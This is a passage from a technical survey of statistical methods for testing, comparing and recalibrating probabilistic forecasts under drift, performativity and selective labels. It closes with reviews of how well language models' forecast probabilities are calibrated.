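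A test that always remains undecided is error-free but not reasonable. Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that cross-calibration is also not reasonable when used to rank forecasters. Suppose one forecaster is certain of rain on the first day, the other says 50 per cent, and they agree afterwards. If the first day is dry, the first forecaster is clearly wrong, but cross-calibration does not count this error because that pair of forecasts never recurs.

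The conditions almost completely determine the test, which depends on the limit of the likelihood ratio. If the two distributions are mutually singular, the test identifies the correct forecaster with certainty. If each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, an error-free test must sometimes remain undecided. In that case, by Blackwell and Dubins' theorem, the two forecasters expect to come to agree anyway.

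After every outcome, the 2019 version divides one unit of confidence between the forecasters in proportion to their products. In the example above, the rival who was certain of rain receives 1/1.9, or 53 per cent, which is close to an even split. A forecaster with correct probabilities has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ending with a share below 5 per cent. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that this rule, too, is essentially the only one that meets their conditions. They also show that for any required accuracy there is a fixed number *K* such that, with high probability, either the informed forecaster gets nearly all the confidence or the two forecasts are close in all but *K* periods.

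These shares are easy to misread as probabilities of being right. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains each day. One forecaster always gives rain a 60 per cent chance, and another always gives it 10 per cent. After five wet days and five dry ones, the first forecaster's product is about 135 times as large as the second's, so its share is 99.3 per cent, even though its forecast is wrong every day because the true chance is 50 per cent.

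### A sceptic who bets against both

The likelihood tests assume that the forecasters' probabilities come from distributions over whole sequences. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* gives a betting version of Blackwell and Dubins' theorem that does not require this assumption. Before each outcome, two forecasters each state probabilities for the entire future. A sceptic bets against each of them from a separate account that starts with one unit. The theorem gives the sceptic a strategy that guarantees at least one of the following on every sequence of outcomes: the total variation distance between the forecasts tends to zero, the first account grows without limit, or the second account does.

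The original 1962 theorem requires absolute continuity. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* describes two forecasters who agree except about two events, A and B. The first gives A a probability of one in a million and B a probability of zero, and the second does the reverse. Neither distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so the original theorem does not apply to them, but the betting version does.

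The strategy is easiest to follow when the forecasters state probabilities only for the next outcome. Suppose one always gives the event a probability of 0.7 and the other always gives it 0.5. The sceptic bets against both, using a probability between theirs. To find it, the sceptic multiplies the two forecasters' probabilities and takes the square root, which gives √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.592 for the event happening and √(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.387 for it not happening. These add up to 0.979 rather than 1, so the sceptic divides both by 0.979 and bets as if the event's probability were 0.604. The table shows what happens to the two accounts in one round.

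| Outcome | Account against 0.7 | Account against 0.5 | Product of the two multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | × 0.863 | × 1.209 | 1.044 |
| It does not happen | × 1.319 | × 0.791 | 1.044 |

One account loses whenever the other gains, but their product grows by the same factor, (1/0.979)², each round whatever the outcome. Their geometric mean, the square root of that product, therefore grows by 1/0.979 each round. After 141 rounds it exceeds 20, so at least one account must have reached 20.

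If one of the forecasters is correct, the sceptic's account against it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. So with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the sceptic discredits the other forecaster within 141 rounds. It usually takes far fewer rounds. If the event happens 70 per cent of the time, the account against 0.5 reaches 20 after about 48 rounds. It takes longest when the event happens about 60 per cent of the time. Both accounts then grow at the same rate, and the sceptic discredits both forecasters at about round 141.

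If neither forecaster is correct, it may still take a long time to reject one of them. If the true frequency is 65 per cent, the account against 0.5 reaches 20 after about 73 rounds, but the account against 0.7 takes about 2,200 rounds. Someone who stopped after a few hundred rounds would have good reason to reject 0.5 but no proof that 0.7 was right.

Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, derives the exact identity behind this calculation. The identity also covers forecasts that change from round to round. For forecasts of 0.4 and 0.3, the guarantee takes 542 rounds, and for 0.7 and 0.65 about 2,100. For yes-or-no events, the sceptic can also ensure that the logarithms of the two accounts add up to at least the sum of the squared gaps between the forecasts. If both accounts stay below 20, that sum is below 2 ln 20 = 5.99, so the forecasts can differ by ten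 percentage points or more in at most 599 rounds, however long the sequence is.

To test forecasts of the infinite future, the sceptic needs bets that cover several outcomes at once. For example, the sceptic can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the next three days are wet, wet and dry, at the price each forecaster's probability implies. Whenever the two forecasts of the whole future differ by more than a set threshold, they also differ noticeably about some finite number of coming outcomes. The sceptic bets on those outcomes as in the one-step case, waits for them, and then looks for another disagreement. By dividing the initial capital among infinitely many versions of this strategy, each with a smaller threshold than the last, the sceptic can exploit any disagreement that keeps recurring.

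But the sceptic may have to wait for an arbitrarily large number of outcomes. Two forecasters may agree about the next ten thousand days and differ only about what happens after that. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* therefore gives no rate of convergence, and calls this a major disadvantage of the theorem.

The paper's April 2024 version also covers evidence that never becomes certain, an idea it takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Nobody announces the outcomes in this setting, so the sceptic can profit only from changes in the forecasters' prices. Two forecasters who never change their prices can't lose anything, however much they disagree. The extended theorem therefore assumes that their probabilities for every finite series of outcomes converge with each other. If they do, the sceptic can ensure that either their probabilities for the whole future also converge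 or at least one account grows without limit, though this result has no rate either.

### Using the disagreement to improve the models

A developer with two models may want to repair both rather than discredit one. Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein published a procedure for this in 2023. It applies to cases drawn from a fixed population, and its users need to agree only on the data.

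Suppose two models assess 10,000 loan applicants. On 1,000 of them, the first model's estimated risk of default is more than ten percentage points higher than the second's. The first model's average for this group is 45 per cent, the second's is 25 per cent, and 30 per cent of the group default. On average, the first model is too high by 15 points and the second too low by 5. As in the construction of a multicalibrated predictor, the remedy is to shift the estimates by the average error. Lowering the first model's estimates for this group by 15 points reduces its Brier score over all 10,000 applicants by 0.00225. The procedure is then repeated on another group where the models disagree, in either direction.

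The corrections must eventually stop, by the same argument as for multicalibration. While the models still differ by more than 10 points on at least 5 per cent of cases, one of them gives the higher forecast in at least half of those cases. On that group, at least one model's average forecast must be wrong by more than 5 points. Correcting it lowers that model's Brier score by at least 0.0000625, so if both scores start at 0.25, at most 8,000 corrections are needed. The models then agree to within 10 points on more than 95 per cent of cases, and neither has a worse Brier score than before.

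Roth and his co-authors prove that the procedure also works when the group frequencies are estimated from a large enough sample. They conclude that two people who agree about the data can't indefinitely maintain two equally good models that differ substantially, because they can use the disagreement to improve one of the models.

Foster and Hart study a related problem in which forecasts arrive one at a time, and they make no assumptions about the outcomes. Each day, a second forecaster sees the first one's forecast and replaces it with the past frequency of rain on days with that forecast. If it has rained on 40 per cent of the days when the first forecaster said 70 per cent, the second says 40 per cent. They call this "calibeating" because the second forecaster beats the first one's Brier score by the first one's calibration score, apart from an error that shrinks over time.

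After *t* forecasts that use *k* different values, the error is at most *k*(ln *t* + 1)/*t*. This error arises because the second forecaster uses the frequency so far rather than the final frequency, which nobody yet knows. The *i*th forecast in a bin adds at most 1/*i* to the total error, and these amounts sum to roughly the logarithm of the number of forecasts in the bin.

The overconfident system in the ten-forecast example states only 0.99 and 0.01 and has a calibration score of 0.036. If a longer record had the same score, the second forecaster would be guaranteed a better Brier score after about 390 forecasts. With eleven possible values, the error bound is 0.087 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.011 after 10,000.

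The second forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the weather. It removes the first forecaster's calibration error and keeps its sorting of the days, so a low refinement score is better evidence of expertise than a low calibration score. The new forecasts may be miscalibrated, but Foster and Hart also give a randomised procedure that calibeats and is also calibrated.

With two forecasters, the same method can use a separate bin for each pair of forecasts, as cross-calibration does. When one forecaster says 40 per cent and the other says 30, the new forecast is the frequency of rain on past days with that pair. Foster and Hart show that in the long run its Brier score is at least as good as that of either forecaster, any weighted average of the two, or any other fixed rule for turning the pair into a single number. The drawback is that the method needs more bins. If each forecaster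 uses eleven values, there are 121 pairs, and the error bound is still 0.12 after 10,000 forecasts.

### When both models make the same mistake

All these methods rely on disagreement, so they reveal little when two models make the same errors. This can easily happen without collusion when the models are trained on the same data. If both were trained on records of an unusually dry decade, for example, both may give a 10 per cent chance to floods that now happen 20 per cent of the time. Their likelihood ratio then stays at 1, the sceptic who bets on a probability between theirs never wins anything, and the reconciliation procedure stops before its first correction.

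The gap between two models' forecasts depends on the correlation of their errors as well as the size of those errors, so a small gap doesn't show that the models are accurate. Suppose each model's probabilities typically differ from the correct ones by 10 percentage points, with no overall bias. If the errors are independent, the two models typically differ from each other by 14 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the models typically differ by only 4.5 points, although neither is any more accurate. Averaging the two forecasts reduces the typical error to 7.1 points when the errors are independent, but only to 9.7 points when their correlation is 0.9.

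A record of outcomes can still expose an error that two forecasters share. When they always give the same probabilities, cross-calibration becomes an ordinary calibration test. A sceptic who suspected that floods had become more common, and bet as if their probability were 20 per cent, would need about 67 forecasts to multiply their starting money by 20 against either model. But the sceptic would need a source other than the two models for that suspicion.

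## What survives when conditions change during use

The two flood models went wrong because the weather changed after their training. Statisticians use the term "drift" for a change over time in the process that generates the cases or their outcomes. When there is drift, a system whose past reports were calibrated can give miscalibrated reports in the future.

Betting tests can assess past reports under any kind of drift, since their guarantee doesn't require the process to stay the same. A claim about future reports needs an assumption that links the past to the future, for instance that the chances stay the same or change slowly. No finite record can establish such an assumption, just as none can verify absolute continuity.

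### Errors that cancel over time

Suppose a system gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of 1,000 days. It rains on 100 of the first 500 days and on 200 of the last 500. Overall it rained on 30 per cent of days, so the expected calibration error is zero, although the reports were ten percentage points too high in the first half and ten too low in the second. The total calibration error that Zhang and others try to reduce can hide the same errors, because it also covers the whole record.

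A sceptic who bet from the start as if the chance were 20 per cent would typically have 20 times the starting capital after about 116 days and about 390,000 times by day 500. Some 160 days later, the sceptic would have lost all the winnings, as happened with the wind forecasts for Schwerin. A second sceptic who started on day 501 and bet as if the chance were 40 per cent would have 20 times the starting capital in about 133 days, but would have to know when to start.

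### What drift does to merging

Blackwell and Dubins' theorem covers a learner whose prior has not ruled out what happens. Suppose a learner is sure that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.5 and never changes, but it is actually 0.3 for 1,000 tosses and 0.7 from then on. The learner gave probability zero to a long-run frequency of 0.7, so absolute continuity fails. About 320 tosses after the change, its forecasts move to 0.5, and they stay 20 percentage points too low forever.

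If the learner's two candidates are 0.3 and 0.7, absolute continuity still holds, because after the change the coin behaves like one of them. The learner's forecasts therefore eventually merge with the truth. But the first 1,000 tosses favour 0.3 by about 339 nats, and undoing that evidence takes roughly another 1,000 tosses. For most of that time the learner's forecast stays near 0.3 while the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, so the theorem holds but is not much use to anyone who has to act on the forecasts.

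A switching mixture is a prior that allows for changes. Suppose the learner thinks that, before toss *t* (from the second toss on), the coin switches to the other bias with probability 1/*t*². This prior gives the actual process, with its one switch before toss 1,001, a weight of at least 1/(4 × 1,001²), or about one in four million. The earlier bound for a prior with a grain of truth then limits the learner's total expected error to 15.2 nats, however long the tossing goes on. The learner who ruled out switches loses about 339. Each further switch adds about 2 ln *t* to the limit, so one before toss 5,001 would add 17 nats. The forecasts become accurate again after the last switch.

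This prior assumes that the switches eventually stop. If they continue at a constant rate, say once in 1,000 tosses on average, the learner can use that rate in its prior instead. Its forecasts are then correct given the past tosses, but they never become as good as those of someone who can see the coin's current bias, because the learner needs about 20 tosses to notice each switch. If the coin switches once in 100 tosses, the learner needs about 14, so its forecasts lag behind the coin for a good part of the time. A constant switching rate in the prior also makes the forecasts slightly worse if the coin has stopped changing, because the learner must always allow for a switch on the next toss. With a rate of one in 1,000, its forecast for a coin of bias 0.3 can never fall below 0.3004.

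Gradual drift has a similar effect. Suppose the bias is near 0.3 and rises by one percentage point every 100 tosses, and a forecaster uses the average of the most recent outcomes. The forecasts are noisy if the window is short and outdated if it is long. The best window is about 350 tosses, which leaves a typical error of three percentage points that more data will not reduce. If the drift were eight times slower, the error would halve.

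Researchers have begun to derive calibration guarantees that depend on how much conditions change. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) measures this change by the number of segments within which the outcomes are independent and follow one distribution. Its algorithms don't need this number as an input, and with a single segment they match the best rate for unchanging conditions up to logarithmic factors. It is still an open question whether their rates are the best possible for intermediate amounts of change.

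### A monitor for changes in calibration

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses the betting method to test whether a model's calibration has changed. Its monitor, PITMonitor, is for models that forecast a quantity as a probability distribution. Like the bets of Arnold and colleagues, it uses the outcome's position in that distribution, known as the probability integral transform (PIT).

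PITMonitor then ranks each new position among all the positions so far. If the positions are independent and their distribution doesn't change, every rank is equally likely. The monitor adjusts the rank by a small random amount and divides it by the number of positions, so that the result is spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the newest of 1,000 positions is the 250th smallest, the result lies between 0.249 and 0.250. The monitor bets on this result using a histogram of earlier results, which has 100 bins in Farran's experiments and starts with one count in each. If a bin holds 15 of 1,000 counts, a result in that bin multiplies the capital by 100 × 15/1,000 = 1.5.

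Since nobody knows when a change will come, the monitor divides its initial unit among infinitely many accounts, one for each possible starting time. The account that starts at forecast *t* receives 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)), so the first gets one half, the second one sixth and the third one twelfth, and all the shares add up to one. If calibration is stable, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, by Ville's inequality. The account that starts at forecast 2,501 has only about a six-millionth of a unit, so it must grow about 125-million-fold to bring the total to 20 by itself. That takes 18.6 nats of evidence, compared with 3.0 if the date were known and the whole unit went to that account. Not knowing the date therefore adds about 2 ln *t* nats, as in the switching mixture.

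Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, an artificial stream of regression problems. He trained a neural network on 10,000 examples and ran 10,000 test streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The change happened suddenly, happened gradually, or started locally and spread in steps to more of the input space. He compared PITMonitor with seven standard detectors at their default settings. The table shows four of these detectors.

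| Monitor | False alarms | Detected: sudden / gradual / spreading | Mean delay in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% / 96.2% / 96.2% | 77 / 189 / 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% / 99.1% / 99.1% | 27 / 27 / 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% / 94.0% / 52.5% | 60 / 168 / 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% / 90.0% / 22.0% | 405 / 666 / 2,050 |
| KSWIN | 97.1% | 2.9% / 2.8% / 2.8% | 16 / 172 / 656 |

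Every detector stopped at its first alarm. PITMonitor's detections and false alarms add up to 100 per cent, so it seems to have detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN was better on every measure in this experiment. But its false-alarm guarantee covers a single window of data, and the number of windows grows with the stream, so its 0.9 per cent false-alarm rate applies to 2,500 stable cases, not to years of monitoring.

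PITMonitor tests whether calibration is stable, so it can miss calibration that has been bad from the start. If a model's distributions have been half as wide as they should be since the first day, the positions pile up at both ends in the same way every day and the monitor raises no alarm. If someone then repairs the model, the monitor may raise an alarm because calibration has changed. Users therefore also need a test of calibration itself, such as the one by Arnold and colleagues.

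The monitor can also miss a change if it doesn't detect it early, because the new positions join the group against which it ranks later ones, and the ranks gradually even out again. A long stable period makes this worse, because the histogram then takes longer to adjust to the new pattern. The 5 per cent limit also assumes that positions are independent, so forecast errors that persist from one day to the next could produce more false alarms.

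### Which loans, and how many

An alarm is more useful if it indicates what to repair. When mortgage rates fall, more borrowers refinance and repay their old loans early. A bank's model may then predict too few early repayments although it still ranks the borrowers correctly. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates the two problems with a formula for the true log-odds of repayment (the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))):

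true log-odds = α + β × stated log-odds.

If the model is calibrated, the level α is 0 and the slope β is 1. A slope below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too far apart.

Suppose the stated probability of early repayment is 4 per cent for one loan and 1 per cent for another, and exactly one is repaid early. The chance that it was the first loan is 80 per cent with a slope of 1 and 71 per cent with a slope of 0.646. The level doesn't affect either figure, because it multiplies the odds of both loans equally. Xu extends this to a month's whole portfolio by taking the number of early repayments as given and betting only on which loans were repaid early.

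He runs three monitors. In the slope product, he bets that the slope has fallen below a fixed boundary. If the slope stays above the boundary, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. In the level sum, he starts a new bet every month and adds up all the bets. A total of 20 signals that the level seems to be more than 0.10 away from zero. For the restart rule, he computes a range of plausible slopes from each starting month, and the rule signals when the ranges no longer have a value in common. If the slope is constant, the rule's average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months, a much weaker guarantee than a 5 per cent limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

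The data were 1.3 million mortgages from the American lender Freddie Mac, followed through 2025. Xu did not use the data from January 2016 to August 2025 until he had settled on the analysis. He compared a model retrained every January with one frozen in 2015, on 20,000 loans a month. The slope had been only 0.759 in the early data used to set up the monitors, so he placed the boundary below that, at 0.646, rather than near the ideal value of 1.

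In the held-out period, the level sum crossed 20 in January 2018 for both models and was above 20 in about 60 per cent of the months. The slope product never crossed 20 for either model. The restart rule signalled a fall in the frozen model's slope in April 2018 and, in a supplementary run, a rise in the retrained model's slope in August 2019. The rise is doubtful, because the average slope was slightly lower after that date (0.927) than before it (0.954). Overall, the evidence favours adjusting the level over rebuilding the models.

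Xu also examined the AUC, which banks monitor every month. It is the chance that the model ranks a random repaid loan above a random unrepaid one. Simulations with a constant slope reproduced 70 per cent of the month-to-month variance in the retrained model's AUC, with a 95 per cent interval from 48 to 100. Most of the monthly changes in AUC that banks see may therefore have nothing to do with the model getting worse.

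A test that ignores the level is slower to detect a change in the slope. In simulations where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, a restarted version of the slope test detected the change in 99 per cent of runs, but with a median delay of 45 months. A simpler chart took 16 months, but it also gave an alarm in 81 per cent of runs with a large change in the level and none in the slope.

### Testing a correction written in advance

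Sometimes people know what is likely to change. A laboratory that replaces an instrument may expect its readings to rise by a certain amount, and can write down corrected forecasts before the first new reading. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) tests such a correction by using it as the sceptic's bet against the original forecasts. If the original forecasts are right, the sceptic still has at most a 5 per cent chance of multiplying the starting stake by 20, even if the experimenter picks each case after seeing the earlier results.

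Choi ran 5,000 simulations of 200 outcomes each. The outcomes had a standard deviation of 0.8, and the change raised their average by about 0.45. The right correction's capital passed 20 in every run, after a median of 16 outcomes. A correction half as large also did so in every run, after a median of 23. One twice as large did so in only 82 per cent of runs, because it was as far from the truth as no correction, so its capital had no tendency to grow. When the average had not changed, the first correction's capital passed 20 in 3.4 per cent of runs.

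A correction can succeed without identifying the cause of the change. Choi also tested a correction that made the forecasts 1.8 times more variable, when only the average had moved, by about 0.6. It passed 20 in 97 per cent of runs. It predicted better than the original forecasts because it allowed for large errors, but a laboratory that took the result as proof of a noisier instrument would look for the wrong fault.

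A user who prefers to ignore small changes can use Choi's method to bet on a shift of 0.55 against a tolerated shift of 0.25. The capital passed 20 in 4 per cent of runs when the true shift was 0.25, in 27 per cent at 0.35, in 83 per cent at 0.45 and in nearly all at 0.55. The 5 per cent limit holds for every shift up to 0.25, but only if the spread of the outcomes has not changed.

### Recalibrating while the forecasts continue

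A user can correct the forecasts as outcomes arrive instead of waiting for an alarm. Platt scaling, a standard correction from 1999, replaces the stated log-odds by *a* times the log-odds plus *b*, with *a* and *b* fitted to past cases. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, update *a* and *b* after every outcome. In one simulation, the inputs drifted so far that the original model's predictions became the reverse of the truth, and the updated correction reversed them.

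Their guarantee holds on every sequence and compares the method with the best single pair of numbers chosen in hindsight. If *a*² + *b*² is at most 4 for that pair, the method's logarithmic score is worse than the pair's by at most about 0.05 nats per forecast after 10,000 forecasts, and by less than 0.001 after a million. But even the best single pair may give bad forecasts. For the system that forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain while the frequency of rain went from 20 per cent in the first half to 40 in the second, the best single pair leaves the forecasts unchanged. A method that never changed them would therefore meet the guarantee and be wrong in both halves.

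Gupta and Ramdas therefore add Foster and Hart's calibeating as a second step. With randomisation, the resulting forecasts are calibrated on every sequence. According to *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026), online recalibration sets a lower standard for the score than calibeating does. Its forecasts must be calibrated but need only score about as well as the original ones.

Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, found that recalibration can bring the calibration error down to ε, while making the Brier score worse by at most ε², with a number of forecasts proportional to 1/ε³. No method can reduce that number by more than a constant factor. Earlier methods needed 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁸. For an error of 0.05, ignoring constants, that means 8,000 forecasts, compared with 160,000 or about 26 billion for the earlier methods.

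Hu and colleagues tested their method on a classifier of cat and dog photographs. They showed it the same 2,000 pictures 100 times, and in the second half of the stream they reversed each label with a probability of 20 per cent. Over the whole stream, the raw forecasts had a calibration error of 0.154 and the recalibrated ones 0.012. Even with a low overall error, a method could be wrong in opposite directions in the two halves. If the classifier was calibrated at first, pictures with a stated probability of 0.99 would be labelled as dogs 99 per cent of the time before the change and about 79 per cent after it. A method that gave them a probability of 0.89 throughout would be calibrated over the whole stream, but about ten points too low in the first half and ten too high in the second. Hu and colleagues report only whole-stream figures, so we can't tell how quickly their method adapted.

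Online recalibration also needs prompt outcomes. If it takes a year to learn whether a borrower defaults, every correction is at least a year behind. Until outcomes arrive, *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses signals that are available immediately, such as changes in the inputs and disagreement among versions of the model. Its full error bound also has a term for changes in how outcomes depend on inputs, but the online version omits it because nobody can compute it without the outcomes.

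### Forecasts that change the outcome

A warning of traffic jams may keep drivers at home, and a warning of a bank run may cause one. Computer scientists call forecasts that affect what they predict performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats this effect as drift caused by deploying the model.

If an event happens with probability *g*(*p*) when the published forecast is *p*, a correct forecast must satisfy *g*(*p*) = *p*, and sometimes no forecast does. Suppose a traffic jam has a 20 per cent chance when its stated probability is at least one half, because drivers then stay at home, and an 80 per cent chance otherwise. Every published forecast is then wrong. This resembles the Oakes–Dawid sequence, but Foster and Vohra's solution of drawing the forecast at random fails here because drivers react to the number drawn.

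Randomising still meets a weaker requirement, that the average forecast should equal the frequency of jams. If the forecaster publishes 40 or 60 per cent with equal probability, both are 50 per cent, even though jams follow 80 per cent of the lower forecasts and 20 per cent of the higher ones. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) defines a range of requirements, from equal averages to a forecast that equals the true distribution of outcomes in every case.

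Several different forecasts can also be correct. If a bank run has a 5 per cent chance when the forecast is below one half and a 90 per cent chance otherwise, then forecasts of 5 and 90 per cent are both correct. A forecaster who always said 90 per cent would pass every calibration test, even though those forecasts were causing the runs.

Proper scores also stop guaranteeing that a correct forecast gets the best expected score. Suppose that publishing a forecast *p* makes the event's probability *g*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The only correct forecast is 0.5, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who states 1 raises the event's probability to 0.9 and expects a score of 0.10. Lower Brier scores are better, so the forecaster gains by publishing a false forecast that makes the event more predictable. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative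 Predictions* (2025) proposes forecasts that are conditional on the variable through which the forecast affects the event, such as the chance of a jam given how many drivers set out. A correct forecast then exists again, but the paper proves that ordinary proper scores generally still fail to elicit it.

A forecaster can also publish a number, observe the new frequency, and publish that instead. With *g*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.8*p* and a first forecast of 0.9, the later forecasts are 0.18, 0.76, 0.30 and 0.66, which slowly approach the correct value of 0.5. If the public reacted more strongly, with 1.2 in place of 0.8, the swings would grow until a forecast reached 0 or 1. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a repeated adjustment that keeps a chosen measure of risk under control at every step, including the last.

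### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank must grant a loan to learn whether the applicant repays it. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) relates it to an older problem in medicine, verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test to only some patients.

Suppose a model assigns 1,000 applicants a 20 per cent risk of default, which is correct for the group as a whole. A loan officer interviews them and accepts the 500 who seem more reliable. Of those accepted, 60 (12 per cent) default, while 28 per cent of those rejected would have defaulted. The bank's record therefore makes the model appear to overestimate risk, even though it is calibrated. A sceptic who bet on 12 per cent against the model's 20 per cent would multiply their starting stake by 20 after about 133 loans. The bet is unfair because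 the officer used information unavailable to the model to decide which outcomes would enter the record. If the bank then recalibrated the model to 12 per cent and stopped the interviews, the default rate would be eight percentage points higher than the new forecast.

Without further assumptions, the record shows only that between 60 and 560 of the 1,000 (6 to 56 per cent) would default. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates ranges of this kind for the average loss in the worst cases, and ranks further outcomes to observe by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. In the example, the bank could lend to 50 randomly chosen applicants whom the officer had rejected. If 14 of them defaulted, the estimate for all 1,000 would be 20 per cent, plus or minus about six percentage points. A bank might accept the cost of these loans, but a random decision may be much harder to defend in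 medicine or criminal justice.

Selection and influence often occur together. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court sees whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases them, and its release policy may change what people do.

### When the model itself changes

A company that rents a language model over the internet may find that the provider has replaced it. A betting test on the stream of reports remains valid, since it doesn't depend on which model produced them. But combining the two models' records may hide the new model's errors. Suppose the old model made 1,000 forecasts at 90 per cent and was right 900 times, and the new one has made 100 at 90 per cent and been right 80 times. The combined record has 980 successes where 990 were expected, which is one standard deviation too few and no cause for concern. The new model's 80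 successes are 3.3 standard deviations below the 90 expected.

The checker should therefore start a new account at each update. This takes less evidence than detecting a change at an unknown date, for which PITMonitor needs about 14 extra nats if the change comes after 1,000 forecasts. It works only if the provider announces its updates and the outcomes arrive before the next update. If a provider updates its model every three months and the questions take a year to settle, no version will have a record while it is in use.

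When another language model grades the answers, a drop in the scores may come from a change in the grader. *Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes this from a change in the system being graded by testing the grader alone on a stream of anchor observations. The paper describes a rolling significance test as the usual practice in industry. On streams where nothing had changed, that test raised a false alarm 75 per cent of the time on one dataset and 67 per cent on another. The betting test raised a false alarm 3 per cent of the time and detected between 83 and 100 per cent of the real changes in the grader.

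## What tests of language models' probabilities have found

Developers of language models rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of capability and safety tests but no calibration measure. The earlier report on GPT-4 did include one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call their review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

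Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, and its value depends on how they ran the test. The model must state its probability without access to the outcome. The researchers must choose the questions without regard to how they turned out, and they need enough separate outcomes to tell errors in the probabilities from bad luck.

### Forecasts of real events

The surest way to keep a model from already knowing an outcome is to ask for its forecast before the event happens. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026) did this for all 104 matches of the tournament. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok each searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual bet of $100. None had a better Brier score than the betting market.

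This test meets the first two conditions, because the outcomes did not yet exist when the models gave their probabilities and the tournament's schedule supplied the questions. It is weaker on the third. If a model gave its favourites a 60 per cent chance and their real chance was 50 per cent, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level on 104 matches would detect the error about two-thirds of the time. If their real chance was 55 per cent, it would detect the error only 28 per cent of the time. The four models' results are also not independent, because the models picked the same favourite in 92 per cent of matches.

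The models' returns on their bets ranged from −18 to +10 per cent. Guo takes this as a sign that they differ as decision-makers, but the return on 104 bets at even odds has a standard deviation of about ten percentage points from luck alone. The share of forecasts in which the models cited the market's odds also varied, from 12 to 100 per cent. A forecaster who copies the odds will be about as well calibrated as the market, regardless of how much they know about football.

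Older results also put models behind the best human forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives early scores from ForecastBench, a continually updated set of forecasting questions. Leading models of 2024 had a Brier score of about 0.136, or 0.122 if they could see the crowd's forecast. The general public scored about 0.121, and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096. Those models are now several generations old, and the scores don't show whether they were poorly calibrated or poor at separating likely events from unlikely ones. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel that looked at calibration on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Leading models were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than forecasting the base rate would have.

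### How backtests go wrong

Live tests are slow, so researchers often run backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet. Paleka and colleagues warned in 2025 that information from after the forecast date can leak into these tests.

Leakage can make an overconfident model look calibrated. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90 per cent to each of its answers to 100 past questions, but is right only 75 per cent of the time when it can't look up or recall the answer. If its training data contained the answers to 60 of the questions, it gets those 60 right and about 30 of the other 40. Its record of about 90 correct answers out of 100 then matches the stated probability, but a user who relies on it for new questions will find it wrong about 25 per cent of the time instead of the expected 10. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve the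 problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* reports that Li and colleagues found in 2026 that prompted "forgetting" does not reproduce real ignorance.

Search can also leak answers. A search engine restricted to old dates may still return a page that someone has since updated, and a single such page can reveal the outcome. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model fine-tuned for forecasting, was right 86 to 94 per cent of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and roughly 30 per cent of the time when they didn't. An article can legitimately mention the right answer as one possibility before the event, but with a difference that large, a few articles published after the cutoff date would change the result.

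The choice of questions can also leak the answer. Suppose a researcher in July 2026 collects questions asked a year earlier about whether various events would happen by the end of 2027. Apart from events that have already been ruled out, the only questions with answers so far are those about events that have happened, and those answers are all yes. A model that correctly gave each event a 30 per cent chance would seem far too cautious on these questions. Wording can also leak information if someone writes the question afterwards. For example, "Who will replace the finance minister in August?" reveals that the minister left.

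*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) put 287 questions, dated 1 July 2026, to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and other models, most of them released after that date. All the models had the same prompt and search tools. To check for leakage, the paper also tested them without search, and the best scored 55 on an accuracy index on which a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised many of the outcomes, though an average could hide a few that they had. The check doesn't test whether the search tools returned later articles. The sample is also modest. If the forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins, a calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, and questions about the same few weeks probably share some causes.

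### Questions with exactly known probabilities

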